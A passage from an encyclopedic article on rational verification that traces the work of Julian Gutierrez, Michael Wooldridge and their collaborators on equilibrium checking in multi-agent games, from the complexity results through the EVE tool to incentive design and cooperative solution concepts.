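# Julian Gutierrez's collaborators and students: rational verification and its path into cooperative AI

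## The people and the problem they shared, 2013 to 2017

Rational verification is a method in computer science for working out how a system of self-interested agents will behave. The user supplies a model of the agents, a goal for each agent and a property to check, and the method determines whether the property holds when every agent rationally pursues its own goal. Julian Gutierrez and Michael Wooldridge developed the method at the University of Oxford from 2013 on, with the researchers Paul Harrenstein, Giuseppe Perelli and Anthony Lin and the doctoral students Muhammad Najib, Thomas Steeples and Lewis Hammond.

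The name "rational verification" dates from a conference paper by Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), *Rational Verification*. Ordinary verification compares a program with a specification that its designer wrote. In a multi-agent system, the agents work for different owners whose wishes may conflict, so there is no single specification for the whole system. The paper uses the example of eBay, where sellers must set a deadline for bids and bidders respond by waiting until the last possible moment, a habit known as sniping. Checking the auction rules alone would show only that sniping is one of a great many possible behaviours. To see that it is the one to expect, the analyst must also consider what the bidders want.

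### The people, and who did what

Gutierrez completed a PhD at Edinburgh, in 2011 according to an older web page by Gutierrez, and then worked at Cambridge and Oxford, first as a postdoctoral researcher and later as an Oxford lecturer. Gutierrez's current post is not quite certain. The University of Oxford's page *Julian Gutierrez* lists a lectureship at Monash University in Australia, but the University of Sussex's page of the same name lists publications up to May 2026 under one of Sussex's research groups, which suggests a more recent move. Wooldridge is a professor at Oxford and led RACE, the European Research Council project that supported much of the early work.

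Harrenstein, Perelli and Lin were co-authors, not students. Harrenstein was in the Oxford department when the work began to appear and was still there in 2021. Perelli finished a doctorate at Naples under Aniello Murano, joined Wooldridge's project in April 2015 and left in July 2018, according to the biography at Sapienza University of Rome, where Perelli is now an associate professor. Lin began collaborating later, from TU Kaiserslautern in Germany, where Najib was a postdoctoral researcher in the group.

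Najib thanks Gutierrez and Wooldridge as supervisors in the thesis *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). Najib has been an assistant professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh since August 2022. The University of Oxford lists Steeples and Hammond as past students on Gutierrez's page. Steeples was at Oxford in 2021, funded by a doctoral training centre for autonomous systems. Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate also supervised Hammond, according to a speaker biography at the Foresight Institute. Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

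Assigning credit within the group takes some care, because most of the joint papers list their authors alphabetically. In the University of Sussex's list, Gutierrez often comes first and Wooldridge last for this reason, as in "Gutierrez, Harrenstein, Perelli, Wooldridge" and "Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli, Wooldridge". Papers that depart from alphabetical order are better evidence. Wooldridge is first on the 2016 paper, ahead of five colleagues in alphabetical order, and Alexis Toumi is first on a 2015 paper about a prototype tool. In 2021 Steeples led a paper on long-run average payoffs and Hammond led one on multi-agent learning. Even this evidence is patchy, because the Sussex list puts the journal version of Steeples's paper under Gutierrez, Steeples and Wooldridge, in alphabetical order again.

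Najib's thesis is good evidence that Najib had a leading role in the work, but weak evidence that any one idea was Najib's alone. Najib declares the thesis original work except where noted, and its chapters cover an algorithm, some easier special cases, the design of incentives and a software tool. But the papers behind those chapters also list Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge as coauthors, and Najib thanks Perelli as a collaborator.

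There is less evidence of who contributed what to the papers of 2013 to 2017. Harrenstein had worked on Boolean games since 2001, and Gutierrez had published alone on bisimulation, a notion of equivalence between systems, in 2009. The joint results build directly on both interests, but this evidence is circumstantial, so it is safer to credit the results to all their authors.

### From model checking to equilibrium checking

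Rational verification builds on model checking, the most successful technique for automatic verification. A model checker takes a finite model of a program and a formula describing acceptable behaviour, and determines whether the program's runs, which are infinite sequences of states, satisfy the formula. The formulas are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. LTL adds a few operators to propositional logic: X ("in the next state"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, G ¬crash means that the system never crashes, and GF p ("always eventually p") means that p is true infinitely often.

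To model the agents' choices, the group replaced the program with a concurrent game. In each state, all agents choose an action simultaneously, and their joint choice determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history of play. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) assigns each agent a strategy and produces exactly one run, ρ(σ). Each agent i has an LTL formula γᵢ as its goal. It prefers any run that satisfies γᵢ to any run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent.

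A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Since each goal is either satisfied or not, this means that for each agent i, either ρ(σ) already satisfies γᵢ, or i has no other strategy that would satisfy it while the others keep theirs. Two questions then replace the model checker's question. E-Nash is whether the formula φ holds on the run of at least one Nash equilibrium, and A-Nash is whether φ holds on the runs of all of them.

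This setup assumes that strategies contain no randomness, so a game may have no equilibrium. In that case, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for every formula, even absurd ones. Whether an equilibrium exists is therefore a separate question, which the group calls Non-Emptiness. The setup also assumes that the agents know the whole game, including each other's goals. Najib concedes that this is "ultimately too strong an assumption" in general but defends it as a first approximation.

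### Iterated Boolean games

The first concrete model grew out of Harrenstein's earlier work. Wooldridge and colleagues trace Boolean games to a 2001 paper by Harrenstein with van der Hoek, Meyer and Witteveen. In a Boolean game, each player has a propositional formula as its goal and controls some true-or-false variables, which it sets in a single round. *Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2014) extended the game to infinitely many rounds and gave the players LTL goals. A conference version appeared in 2013 and the journal version in 2015.

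Strategies in this model are finite state machines. A player's machine reads what everyone did in the last round, moves to a new internal state and outputs new values for the player's variables. Such machines cannot count without limit, so they cannot produce some runs. This limitation does not matter for LTL goals, since for every satisfiable LTL formula, some profile of machines can produce a run that satisfies it.

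A small game shows how the two equilibrium questions differ from ordinary model checking. Player 1 controls p and wants p to be true infinitely often (GF p). Player 2 controls q and wants p and q to be true together infinitely often (GF(p ∧ q)).

If p is true only finitely often in a profile, player 1's goal fails, even though player 1 could have achieved it by setting p to true in every round, whatever player 2 did. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium, so p is true infinitely often in every equilibrium. This does not hold in every possible run, because the rules allow player 1 to keep p false.

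Player 2's goal is less secure, because it fails in some equilibria. If both players always set their variables to true, both goals hold and the profile is an equilibrium. But suppose player 2 always keeps q false, and player 1 uses a two-state machine that keeps p true up to and including the first round in which q is true, then sets p to false forever. Player 1 achieves GF p, and player 2 does not achieve its goal. This profile is also an equilibrium, because if player 2 set q to true, p ∧ q would be true in that one round and never again.

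| Property | On some run | On every run | In some equilibrium (E-Nash) | In every equilibrium (A-Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF p | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GF(p ∧ q) | yes | no | yes | no |
| p false from some point on | yes | no | no | no |

Player 1's threat is questionable because carrying it out would ruin player 1's own goal. Nash equilibrium still allows it, since the threat is never carried out on the equilibrium run. A stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules the threat out by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history. In this game it also guarantees player 2's goal, because after any history player 1 must eventually return to p, and player 2 can time q to match. Gutierrez and colleagues studied a weaker refinement that considers only histories the profile itself produces. The threat is allowed under this refinement because q never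 becomes true.

The folk theorems in the theory of repeated games use threats of this kind to show that repetition can sustain many more outcomes than a single round. Gutierrez and colleagues proved versions for players whose goals have the form G φ, with φ a plain propositional formula. They call a player punishable if the others can set their variables so that φ is false whatever that player does. A player who is not punishable achieves its goal in every equilibrium. If an LTL formula is consistent with the goals of the unpunishable players, some equilibrium satisfies it. Beyond guaranteeing those players' goals, rationality alone therefore does little to narrow down what a system can do.

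### What the questions cost

Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. For each player whose goal fails, the algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues translates the other players' machines into an LTL formula of modest size and tests whether that formula and the player's goal can be true together. If they can, the player has a profitable deviation. LTL satisfiability is itself PSPACE-complete, so checking a given profile is no harder than ordinary LTL model checking.

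E-Nash and A-Nash are much harder. Both are 2EXPTIME-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time, where the number of steps can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The difficulty comes from LTL synthesis, which Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved 2EXPTIME-complete in 1989. In synthesis, a system player E and an environment player A control separate variables, and the problem is to decide whether E has a strategy that makes a formula φ true whatever A does.

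Synthesis becomes an equilibrium question if E has the goal φ and A the goal ¬φ. If E has a winning strategy, pairing it with any strategy of A gives an equilibrium satisfying φ, because φ holds and A cannot make it false by changing strategy. Conversely, if some equilibrium satisfies φ, then A has failed and no change of strategy would help, so E's strategy wins against every strategy of A. A procedure for E-Nash would therefore solve synthesis. A-Nash is equally hard, because φ holds in some equilibrium exactly when ¬φ does not hold in all of them.

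In their 2021 survey *Rational Verification*, Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues give a shorter argument. They consider whether φ holds in every equilibrium of the same two-player game, and state that it does exactly when E can win. This is not quite right when the players move simultaneously, as they do in the survey's game, though the theorem itself still holds. Let φ be the condition that p and q agree in the first round, where E chooses p and A chooses q. E cannot force agreement, but there is no equilibrium either, because whoever loses could win by switching. So φ holds vacuously in every equilibrium, even though E cannot win. The equivalence is sound when the players take turns, because one of them then always has a winning strategy.

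In the original proof, Gutierrez and colleagues added two players who, whenever φ fails, compete over whether two extra variables match. One of the two is always dissatisfied, so an equilibrium can exist only where φ holds. This makes deciding whether a game has any equilibrium as hard as synthesis. For the upper bound, they openly relied on the 2010 solution to a problem called rational synthesis by Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, who had already combined LTL with Nash equilibrium.

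E-Nash is easier in some special cases. For goals of the form G φ, where φ is propositional, the folk theorem reduces it to finding the unpunishable players and then testing a single formula, and the complexity drops to PSPACE.

### Reactive modules games

In an iterated Boolean game, a player can set its variables to any values in any round, but few real programs have that freedom. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge addressed this in 2017 by using Reactive Modules, a modelling language that model checkers already used. Each agent is a module with its own variables and a list of guarded commands. Each command pairs a condition with an update that the agent may choose when the condition is true. Abate and colleagues illustrate the language with a module that starts a variable x as either true or false and flips it in every later round.

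The 2016 paper gives another example, a file-sharing network with two agents. In each round, an agent either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading. Both agents want to download infinitely often. Wooldridge and colleagues used EAGLE, the prototype tool from Toumi's paper, to check whether given strategy profiles were equilibria. If both agents always download, neither gets anything, but the profile is an equilibrium because neither can gain by starting to upload. If both alternate in step, starting with an upload, they again get nothing, but either could gain by shifting out of phase, so this profile is not an equilibrium. In other equilibria, both agents achieve their goal.

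The richer language does not make these problems harder when goals are written in LTL. According to Abate and colleagues, checking a profile remains PSPACE-complete, and E-Nash and A-Nash remain 2EXPTIME-complete. Checking a profile is harder when goals are written in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the whole tree of possible futures rather than a single run. The problem then becomes EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest solvable in singly exponential time. Naive algorithms are impractical for problems this complex, so a later tool, EVE, needed special techniques.

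### When equivalent systems have different equilibria

Model checkers handle large systems partly by shrinking them. Two models are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that matching states carry the same labels, and the same joint action always leads from matching states to matching states. Bisimilar models satisfy the same LTL formulas, so a tool can safely merge duplicate states before checking a formula. Gutierrez, Harrenstein, Perelli and Wooldridge (2018) showed in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* that such merging is not safe for equilibria. They presented the result at a conference in 2017 and published the full version in 2019.

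Their counterexample has three players. Player 1 wants p to be true at some point, player 2 wants q to be true at some point, and player 3 wants neither ever to be true. If players 1 and 2 both play action a in the first round, the system enters a dead end where p and q stay false. If only player 1 deviates, the system goes to state s₁, and if only player 2 deviates, it goes to state s₁′. These two states are duplicates. In either state, player 3 must pick one of four actions. Two give player 1 a chance of reaching p and player 2 no chance of reaching q, and the other two do the reverse.

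When the duplicates are kept apart, player 3 can tell who deviated and gives the opening to the player who did not. The deviator gains nothing, so staying with a is an equilibrium. When the duplicates are merged, player 3 sees only that somebody deviated and must settle on one action in advance. That action leaves an opening for either player 1 or player 2, and that player will deviate to take it. A run on which p or q comes true is not stable either, because player 3 could have blocked it with a different choice. The merged game therefore has no equilibrium.

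The trouble lies in what strategies may observe. In the usual definition a strategy depends on the sequence of states, and that sequence changes when a tool splits or merges states. Gutierrez and colleagues offer three replacements, each of which keeps equilibria intact across bisimilar models:

- Strategies may depend on the full record of everyone's actions.
- Strategies may depend only on the labels of the states visited, meaning which variables were true.
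- Strategies may depend on states, but must choose the same action after histories that are bisimilar step by step.

All three repairs make the answer consistent, but the answer depends on which one is used. If player 3 can see actions, the example has an equilibrium in both versions, because the record shows who deviated. If player 3 can see only labels, neither version has one. A modeller still has to decide what the agents in the real system can see.

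Under the usual definition, the problem does not arise in two-player games with LTL goals, or in iterated Boolean games and reactive modules games with any number of players. The game with p and q above belongs to both groups. Iterated Boolean games are unaffected because the state is the list of values that the players have just chosen, so states, labels and actions all carry the same information. The problem can arise in general concurrent games with three or more players, where Gutierrez and colleagues found that stronger notions such as subgame-perfect equilibrium fail in the same way. Najib therefore built the thesis's main algorithm on strategies that remain valid across all bisimilar versions of a system.

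## Najib and Perelli: algorithms, a tool and incentives, 2018 to 2024

By 2017 the group knew how hard E-Nash and A-Nash were but had no practical way to solve them. Its prototype, EAGLE, could check a strategy profile that the user supplied but could not search for one. The known search procedures translated the problem into automata on infinite trees. Najib, Perelli, Gutierrez and Wooldridge found a more direct method and used it to build the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes both the method and the tool in full.

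### Finding equilibria through punishment

Only agents that miss their goals, the losers, can have a reason to deviate. The method therefore looks for runs on which the other agents could punish any loser that deviated, at any point, by preventing it from ever achieving its goal. Player 1's threat in the earlier game with p and q was a punishment of this kind.

The method has five steps:

1. Turn each agent's LTL goal into a deterministic parity automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and moves between numbered states of its own. The run satisfies the goal exactly when the smallest number that recurs forever is even. Combine the automata with the original game, so that each state of the new game also records where every automaton stands.
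2. Guess which agents achieve their goals. The algorithm tries every possible set of winners in turn.
3. For each loser, solve a parity game between that agent and a coalition of all the others. In each round the coalition commits to its actions and the loser then responds. The states from which the coalition can win make up the loser's punishment region.
4. Delete every state outside any loser's punishment region. Also delete every joint action from which a loser could escape its region by changing its own action alone.
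5. Search what remains for a run that satisfies all the winners' goals and the property φ. If such a run exists, the answer to E-Nash is yes. If no set of winners yields one, the answer is no.

For A-Nash, the algorithm searches for an equilibrium that satisfies ¬φ and returns yes if there is none. The coalition moves first in step 3 because a deviating agent chooses its new strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed.

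Parity conditions depend only on what recurs forever, so a punishment works no matter when it starts, and the coalition needs no memory of earlier play to carry it out. This also lets the algorithm construct equilibrium strategies in which each agent follows the chosen run and punishes whoever deviates from it.

In the example of the file-sharing network, a download succeeds only while the other agent uploads. Either agent can keep the other from getting files by downloading forever, so every state lies in both punishment regions and step 4 deletes nothing. Every run of the network is therefore the outcome of some equilibrium, including the run on which both agents switch between uploading and downloading at the same time and neither ever gets a file. Simple alternating strategies do not sustain that run, but strategies that add a threat to download forever do.

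The running time is still doubly exponential in the length of the goals because of step 1. The automaton for an LTL goal of length m can have around 2 to the power 2ᵐ states, and the later steps work on a game of that size. The running time is polynomial in the number of states of the original game and exponential in the number of agents, since n agents have 2ⁿ possible sets of winners. No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case, because E-Nash includes LTL synthesis. The method's advantage is that it solves E-Nash using parity games, for which good software already existed.

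It also has to assume that agents can observe the whole game. With imperfect information and more than two players, no algorithm can determine in every case whether an equilibrium exists. Najib argues that assuming full information is reasonable in some systems, such as self-driving traffic, where a car gains little by hiding its destination.

### EVE and its limits

EVE takes as input a system written as reactive modules, an LTL goal for each module and an LTL property to check. It solves E-Nash, A-Nash and Non-Emptiness (whether any equilibrium exists), and can also produce the agents' strategies. It is written in Python and uses existing software for two of the heaviest tasks, LTL2BA to translate formulas and PGSolver to solve parity games. It computes each agent's punishment region once and reuses it for every set of winners.

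Najib was probably EVE's main developer, since Najib's thesis describes the tool and shows how to translate its models into the input language of a rival tool, MCMAS. But the University of Sussex lists the 2018 tool paper under all four names in alphabetical order, so the listing doesn't show who wrote the code.

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with the only two other tools they knew of that could reason about temporal properties of equilibria. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria in concurrent games but does not accept LTL goals. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, has a specification language that can express that an equilibrium exists, but it supports only strategies without memory.

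One test system was a gossip protocol, in which servers holding copies of the same data exchange updates. Each server either serves clients or gossips, and its goal is to gossip infinitely often. The other system was a replica control protocol, in which agents queue for access to a data item and vote on one another's requests. Each agent wants its own request to succeed infinitely often. The table gives times in seconds on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The first figure in each pair is for Non-Emptiness and the second for E-Nash, and "out" means the tool passed the two-hour limit.

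| System | Agents | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 / 3.5 | 0.8 / 548 | 761 / 3,258 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 / 634 | 255 / out | out / out |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 / out | 5,156 / out | out / out |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 / out | out / out | out / out |
| Replica control | 5 | 6 | 112 | 1.4 / 2.7 | 6.9 / 1,547 | 1,729 / 6,591 |
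| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 / 486 | out / out | out / out |

EVE was clearly the fastest tool on all but the smallest systems, where MCMAS was faster by less than two seconds. The E-Nash figures exaggerate EVE's lead because PRALINE and MCMAS don't support E-Nash directly, so the group had to restate the question as a larger game with two extra players. Non-Emptiness is the fairer comparison, and on a system of seven gossiping servers EVE solved it about 25 times faster than PRALINE. Gutierrez and colleagues write that both other tools performed poorly beyond 100 transitions, but this understates PRALINE's performance, since it solved Non-Emptiness for a system with 2,187.

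The gossip test mainly measures speed. The group used it to confirm that no equilibrium has all the servers gossiping forever, and that in every equilibrium some server returns to its clients infinitely often. Both facts follow from the protocol's rules, because servers that gossip at the same time must go back to serving in the next step. An ordinary model checker could have established them without considering the servers' goals.

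Another experiment used the three-player game from the work on bisimulation. With the duplicate states merged, EVE was the only one of the three tools to find an equilibrium, because only its strategies can depend on the players' actions.

The grid-world experiment is closer to the purpose of rational verification. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with randomly placed obstacles. Each must move at every step, and its goal is to reach the diagonally opposite corner. The designer asks whether some equilibrium keeps them from ever colliding. The answer depends on the layout. In one 4×4 grid, only one robot can wait safely, by stepping back and forth between two squares while the other passes, and no collision-free equilibrium lets both reach their corners.

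On 7×7 grids, which had 228 states on average, EVE took about 18 seconds for Non-Emptiness and 49 seconds for E-Nash. Going from 4×4 to 5×5 grids raised the average E-Nash time from 1.6 to 22.5 seconds, although the number of states little more than doubled. Coordinates on the larger grid need an extra binary digit, which lengthens the "no collision" formula that EVE must turn into an automaton.

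Throughout the tests, the bottleneck is building the parity game from LTL formulas. Once EVE has built it, finding an equilibrium is fairly quick. With seven gossiping servers and only 128 states, EVE could no longer answer E-Nash or A-Nash within two hours. It can handle small protocol models, but most deployed software is far larger.

### Goals that make the problem easier

Since the formulas cause most of the cost, the group looked for simpler kinds of goal. It presented the first results in 2019, and Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, give the full version. One option is GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

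(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF θ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF θₖ),

where each ψ and θ is a plain propositional formula. An example is "if requests keep arriving, responses keep being sent". The other option replaces goals with mean payoffs. Each state gives each agent a whole-number reward, and an agent wants to maximise its long-run average reward per step.

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
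|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

GR(1) goals are easier because the algorithm can track them with two counters instead of a huge automaton. One counter steps through the conditions ψ₁ to ψₘ as the run meets them and returns to zero after the last, and the other does the same for the θs. The goal holds if the second counter returns to zero infinitely often or the first does so only finitely often. The game grows only modestly, and the algorithm can compute each punishment region in polynomial time. If the property is in LTL, the final search for a run is ordinary LTL model checking, which explains the PSPACE result. If the property is also in GR(1), that search becomes easy too, and the main remaining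 difficulty comes from the number of agents.

Gutierrez and colleagues call this last case fixed-parameter tractable, but their bound supports a slightly weaker claim. The bound contains the size of the goals raised to the power of the number of agents, whereas the standard definition requires an exponent that does not grow with the parameter. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed number of agents, but the degree of the polynomial grows with that number.

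GR(1) is also less expressive than LTL. It can express the gossip servers' goals but not "reach the corner" or "never collide", because GR(1) formulas describe only what recurs. To express those goals, a modeller would have to add variables to the game that record whether a robot has arrived or crashed.

Mean payoffs avoid automata for the agents' goals altogether, and the punishment idea carries over. An agent's punishment value in a state is the highest average it can secure from there when everyone else plays against it. A run is an equilibrium outcome if each agent i has a threshold zᵢ such that no deviation leads to a state worth more than zᵢ to it, and the run pays it at least zᵢ. The algorithm guesses the thresholds, deletes the moves that would allow a better deviation, and searches for a run that pays enough and satisfies the property. (The published procedure says to delete states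 whose punishment value is at most zᵢ, which reverses the inequality. The theorem behind it is stated correctly.)

With an LTL property, this search is again a form of model checking and takes polynomial space. With a GR(1) property, the search can use a linear program with one variable per transition, which counts how often a repeating cycle takes it. The problem is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. These are worst-case complexity results, and the group left implementation to future work.

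### Equilibrium design

If verification shows that a system has only bad equilibria, or a mix of good and bad ones, the designer may want to change the agents' incentives. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) studied how to do this with subsidies in mean-payoff games.

A subsidy scheme κ assigns a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 to each agent i and state s, and the agent receives this amount on top of its usual reward whenever the system is in s. The scheme's cost is the sum of all these numbers and must not exceed a budget β. Given a property φ, the designer can seek weak or strong implementation. Weak implementation requires a scheme within budget under which at least one Nash equilibrium satisfies φ. Strong implementation requires a scheme within budget under which at least one Nash equilibrium exists and all of them satisfy φ. Without the existence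 requirement, a scheme that eliminated every equilibrium would count as a success.

Suppose a single agent can stay in either of two loops, A and B, or switch between them at any time. Each step in A earns it 1 and each step in B earns 0. The designer wants the agent to visit B infinitely often (GF B).

Without a subsidy, the agent does best by settling in A, so no equilibrium satisfies the property. A subsidy of 1 in B makes the two loops equally good. Every strategy then earns an average of 1 and is an equilibrium, including staying in B forever and staying in A forever. A budget of 1 therefore achieves weak but not strong implementation. With a subsidy of 2, staying in B earns more than staying in A, so the agent must eventually settle in B to get the best average. Staying in A is no longer an equilibrium, so a budget of 2 achieves strong implementation. Any subsidy above 1 would have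 the same effect, but subsidies must be whole numbers.

In this example, the budget counts the subsidy of 2 once, although the agent collects it at every step forever. The budget is therefore better understood as a limit on how far the designer may alter the reward table than as money to spend. Subsidies also cannot control what happens early in a run. If the designer wanted the agent never to enter A, no budget would achieve strong implementation, because a few early steps in A do not change a long-run average.

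Weak implementation is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties, the same as E-Nash in mean-payoff games. Choosing the subsidies adds no complexity, since the algorithm can guess them along with the thresholds. Strong implementation is also PSPACE-complete for LTL, but for GR(1) it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class generally believed to be harder than NP. It is harder because the problem is to decide whether there is a scheme under which all equilibria satisfy φ. Gutierrez and colleagues also studied how to find the smallest sufficient budget. For GR(1) properties, this can be done by binary search, solving an implementation problem for each budget tried.

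All of these results assume that the designer knows the whole game, including how much each agent values each state. Much of mechanism design in economics deals with people who can misreport what they want, a problem that equilibrium design leaves aside.

### Social welfare and payments between agents

A scheme can satisfy the designer's property and still leave the agents badly off. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023) therefore added a designer who also cares about the agents' payoffs in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, published in a journal in December 2024. The article considers two measures, utilitarian welfare (the sum of the payoffs) and egalitarian welfare (the payoff of the worst-off agent). Neither measure changes the complexity of weak or strong implementation. The group's 2022 paper on complexity shows why utilitarian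 welfare is easy to handle in verification. The paper adds a dummy agent that cannot affect play and whose reward in each state is the sum of everyone else's, so a welfare target becomes a minimum payoff for the dummy agent.

The 2023 article illustrates the design problem with two robots that shuttle between opposite corners of a 3×2 grid. Each has two equally short routes, one through each middle square, and earns an average of ½ per step on either. In some equilibria the robots take different routes, and in others they repeatedly meet in the same middle square. Assigning each robot its own middle square and paying it extra for using that square removes the equilibria in which they meet.

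David Hyland, at Oxford, took the work on incentives further. The University of Sussex lists Hyland first, ahead of Gutierrez and Wooldridge, on two papers from 2023. The names are not in alphabetical order, which suggests that Hyland led both papers. One is *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*. The other, *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, also cites economic research on moral hazard in teams and on congestion taxes.

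In 2024 Hyland joined Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge on *Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games*, a paper about a model in which the agents themselves provide the incentives. Every action uses or produces energy, and an agent can take only the actions it has enough energy for. Agents still care only about their LTL goals, so they value energy only as a means to those goals. Before play begins, each agent may give some of its energy to others.

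The paper's example has two robots that must travel together to service one site on the left and another on the right. The first robot's goal is to have the left site serviced, and the second robot's goal is to have the right site serviced. A trip to the right uses one unit of the first robot's energy and two units of the second's. Both robots start with just enough energy, so an equilibrium exists in which they service both sites. If the second robot started with only one unit, it could never make the trip to the right or achieve its goal. If the first robot had a unit to spare, giving it to the second would restore the original equilibrium. The first robot might have good reason to do this, since it needs the second robot to travel with it to the left site.

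Deciding whether some combination of gifts and strategies is stable is 2EXPTIME-complete, both for Nash equilibrium and for the core, which also considers deviations by groups. Rational verification with LTL goals already had this worst-case complexity, so adding energy limits and gifts does not increase it. The goals are again written in full LTL, which keeps the problem from becoming easier.

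## Steeples, Lin, Hammond and Najib: payoffs, coalitions and chance, 2018 to 2026

An agent with an LTL goal either achieves it or misses it. A robot that has to reach the far corner of a grid meets this goal equally well whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, and however much battery it uses. Steeples (2023) identifies this as one of two shortcomings in the earlier work, the other being that agents can take any action at any time, regardless of the resources it requires. Steeples wanted to ask questions such as whether a fleet of self-driving cars has enough power to reach its destination safely. *Quantitative rational verification*, Steeples's Oxford doctoral thesis, adds mean-payoff rewards to the agents' goals and makes some actions available only to agents that have the resources for them.

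### What simple strategies make easier

Part of this work had appeared two years earlier in *Mean-Payoff Games with ω-Regular Specifications* (Steeples, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2021). The paper gave agents mean payoffs and replaced LTL with a simpler language for the designer's property. The language's basic statement is Inf(F), which means that the run visits at least one state in the set F infinitely often. The designer combines such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

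Their example has four robots carrying parcels through a warehouse. A robot gets a payoff of 1 for each delivery, and robots that collide get −999 at every later step. The designer wants every robot i to keep collecting and delivering, written Inf(Pᵢ) ∧ Inf(Dᵢ), where Pᵢ and Dᵢ are the states where robot i is at a pick-up point and a delivery point. Some equilibria have this property, but in another, two robots shuttle back and forth while threatening to crash into the other two if those two ever leave their starting positions.

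E-Nash is NP-complete for these properties and PSPACE-complete for LTL properties. The GR(1) formula GF ψ is the same as Inf(F), where F is the set of states in which ψ is true, so the language can express every GR(1) formula with the same worst-case complexity. Like GR(1), it cannot express "never collide" without changes to the game.

Steeples and colleagues also considered memoryless strategies, which choose an action from the current state alone. Checking whether a given profile of these strategies is an equilibrium takes polynomial time. The algorithm runs the profile until a state repeats and calculates each agent's average payoff. For each agent, it then holds the other strategies fixed and uses Karp's algorithm, which finds the cycle with the best average, to see whether that agent could do better. If strategies have memory, the run starts to repeat only when their internal states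 repeat too, and the number of combinations of these states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The restriction does little to simplify E-Nash, which is NP-complete with or without memory. It also rules out sensible behaviour, since agents that cannot remember whose turn it was last often cannot take turns.

### Groups that deviate together

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by single agents. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kraus and Wooldridge (2019) give an example in which two players could do better by deviating together. Player 1 controls p, player 2 controls q, and both want G(p ∧ q). If both keep their variables false forever, the profile is a Nash equilibrium because neither can achieve the goal alone, but they could achieve it together by keeping both variables true.

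To take account of groups, Gutierrez and colleagues used the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. It applies when agents can make binding agreements, although the paper leaves open how they would reach them. A group has a beneficial deviation from a strategy profile if none of its members achieves its goal under that profile and the group has a joint strategy that achieves all their goals whatever the other agents do. The core is the set of profiles from which no group has a beneficial deviation.

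Deviating is hard because the deviating agents must gain whatever the other agents do. In the earlier game, where player 1 wants GF p and player 2 wants GF(p ∧ q), suppose that p is always true and q always false. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 would gain by setting q to true, but it is in the core. Player 2 cannot be sure of gaining, since player 1 could respond by making p false forever, and player 1 has no reason to join a deviation. The core can therefore contain outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

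Gutierrez and colleagues handle this case with a second definition, under which a group needs to gain only against responses that leave the other agents no worse off than before. Player 1 would fail to achieve its own goal if it made p false forever, so player 2 can disregard that response and deviate.

With LTL goals, the core in the first sense is never empty. Suppose a largest possible group that can guarantee all its members' goals does so, while everyone else plays arbitrarily. If a second group had a beneficial deviation, all its members' goals would have been unmet, so the two groups would not overlap. Each group could guarantee its goals whatever the other players did, so together they would form a larger group that could guarantee all its members' goals. This contradicts the choice of the first group as a largest one.

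The counterparts of E-Nash and A-Nash are E-Core, the problem of deciding whether a property holds in some profile in the core, and A-Core, the problem of deciding whether it holds in every such profile. Both are 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm for E-Core can try each possible set of winners, checking that some run satisfies the property and exactly those agents' goals, and that no group of losers could force all of its members' goals to be satisfied. The second check is a form of LTL synthesis, which is also what makes E-Nash hard.

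The journal version, *Cooperative concurrent games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), appeared online in October 2022 and added Steeples and Szymon Kowara as authors. Kowara is not listed on the preprint (Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), which suggests that Kowara joined during revision. The author lists are alphabetical, so they do not show what Steeples or Kowara contributed.

### The core with mean payoffs

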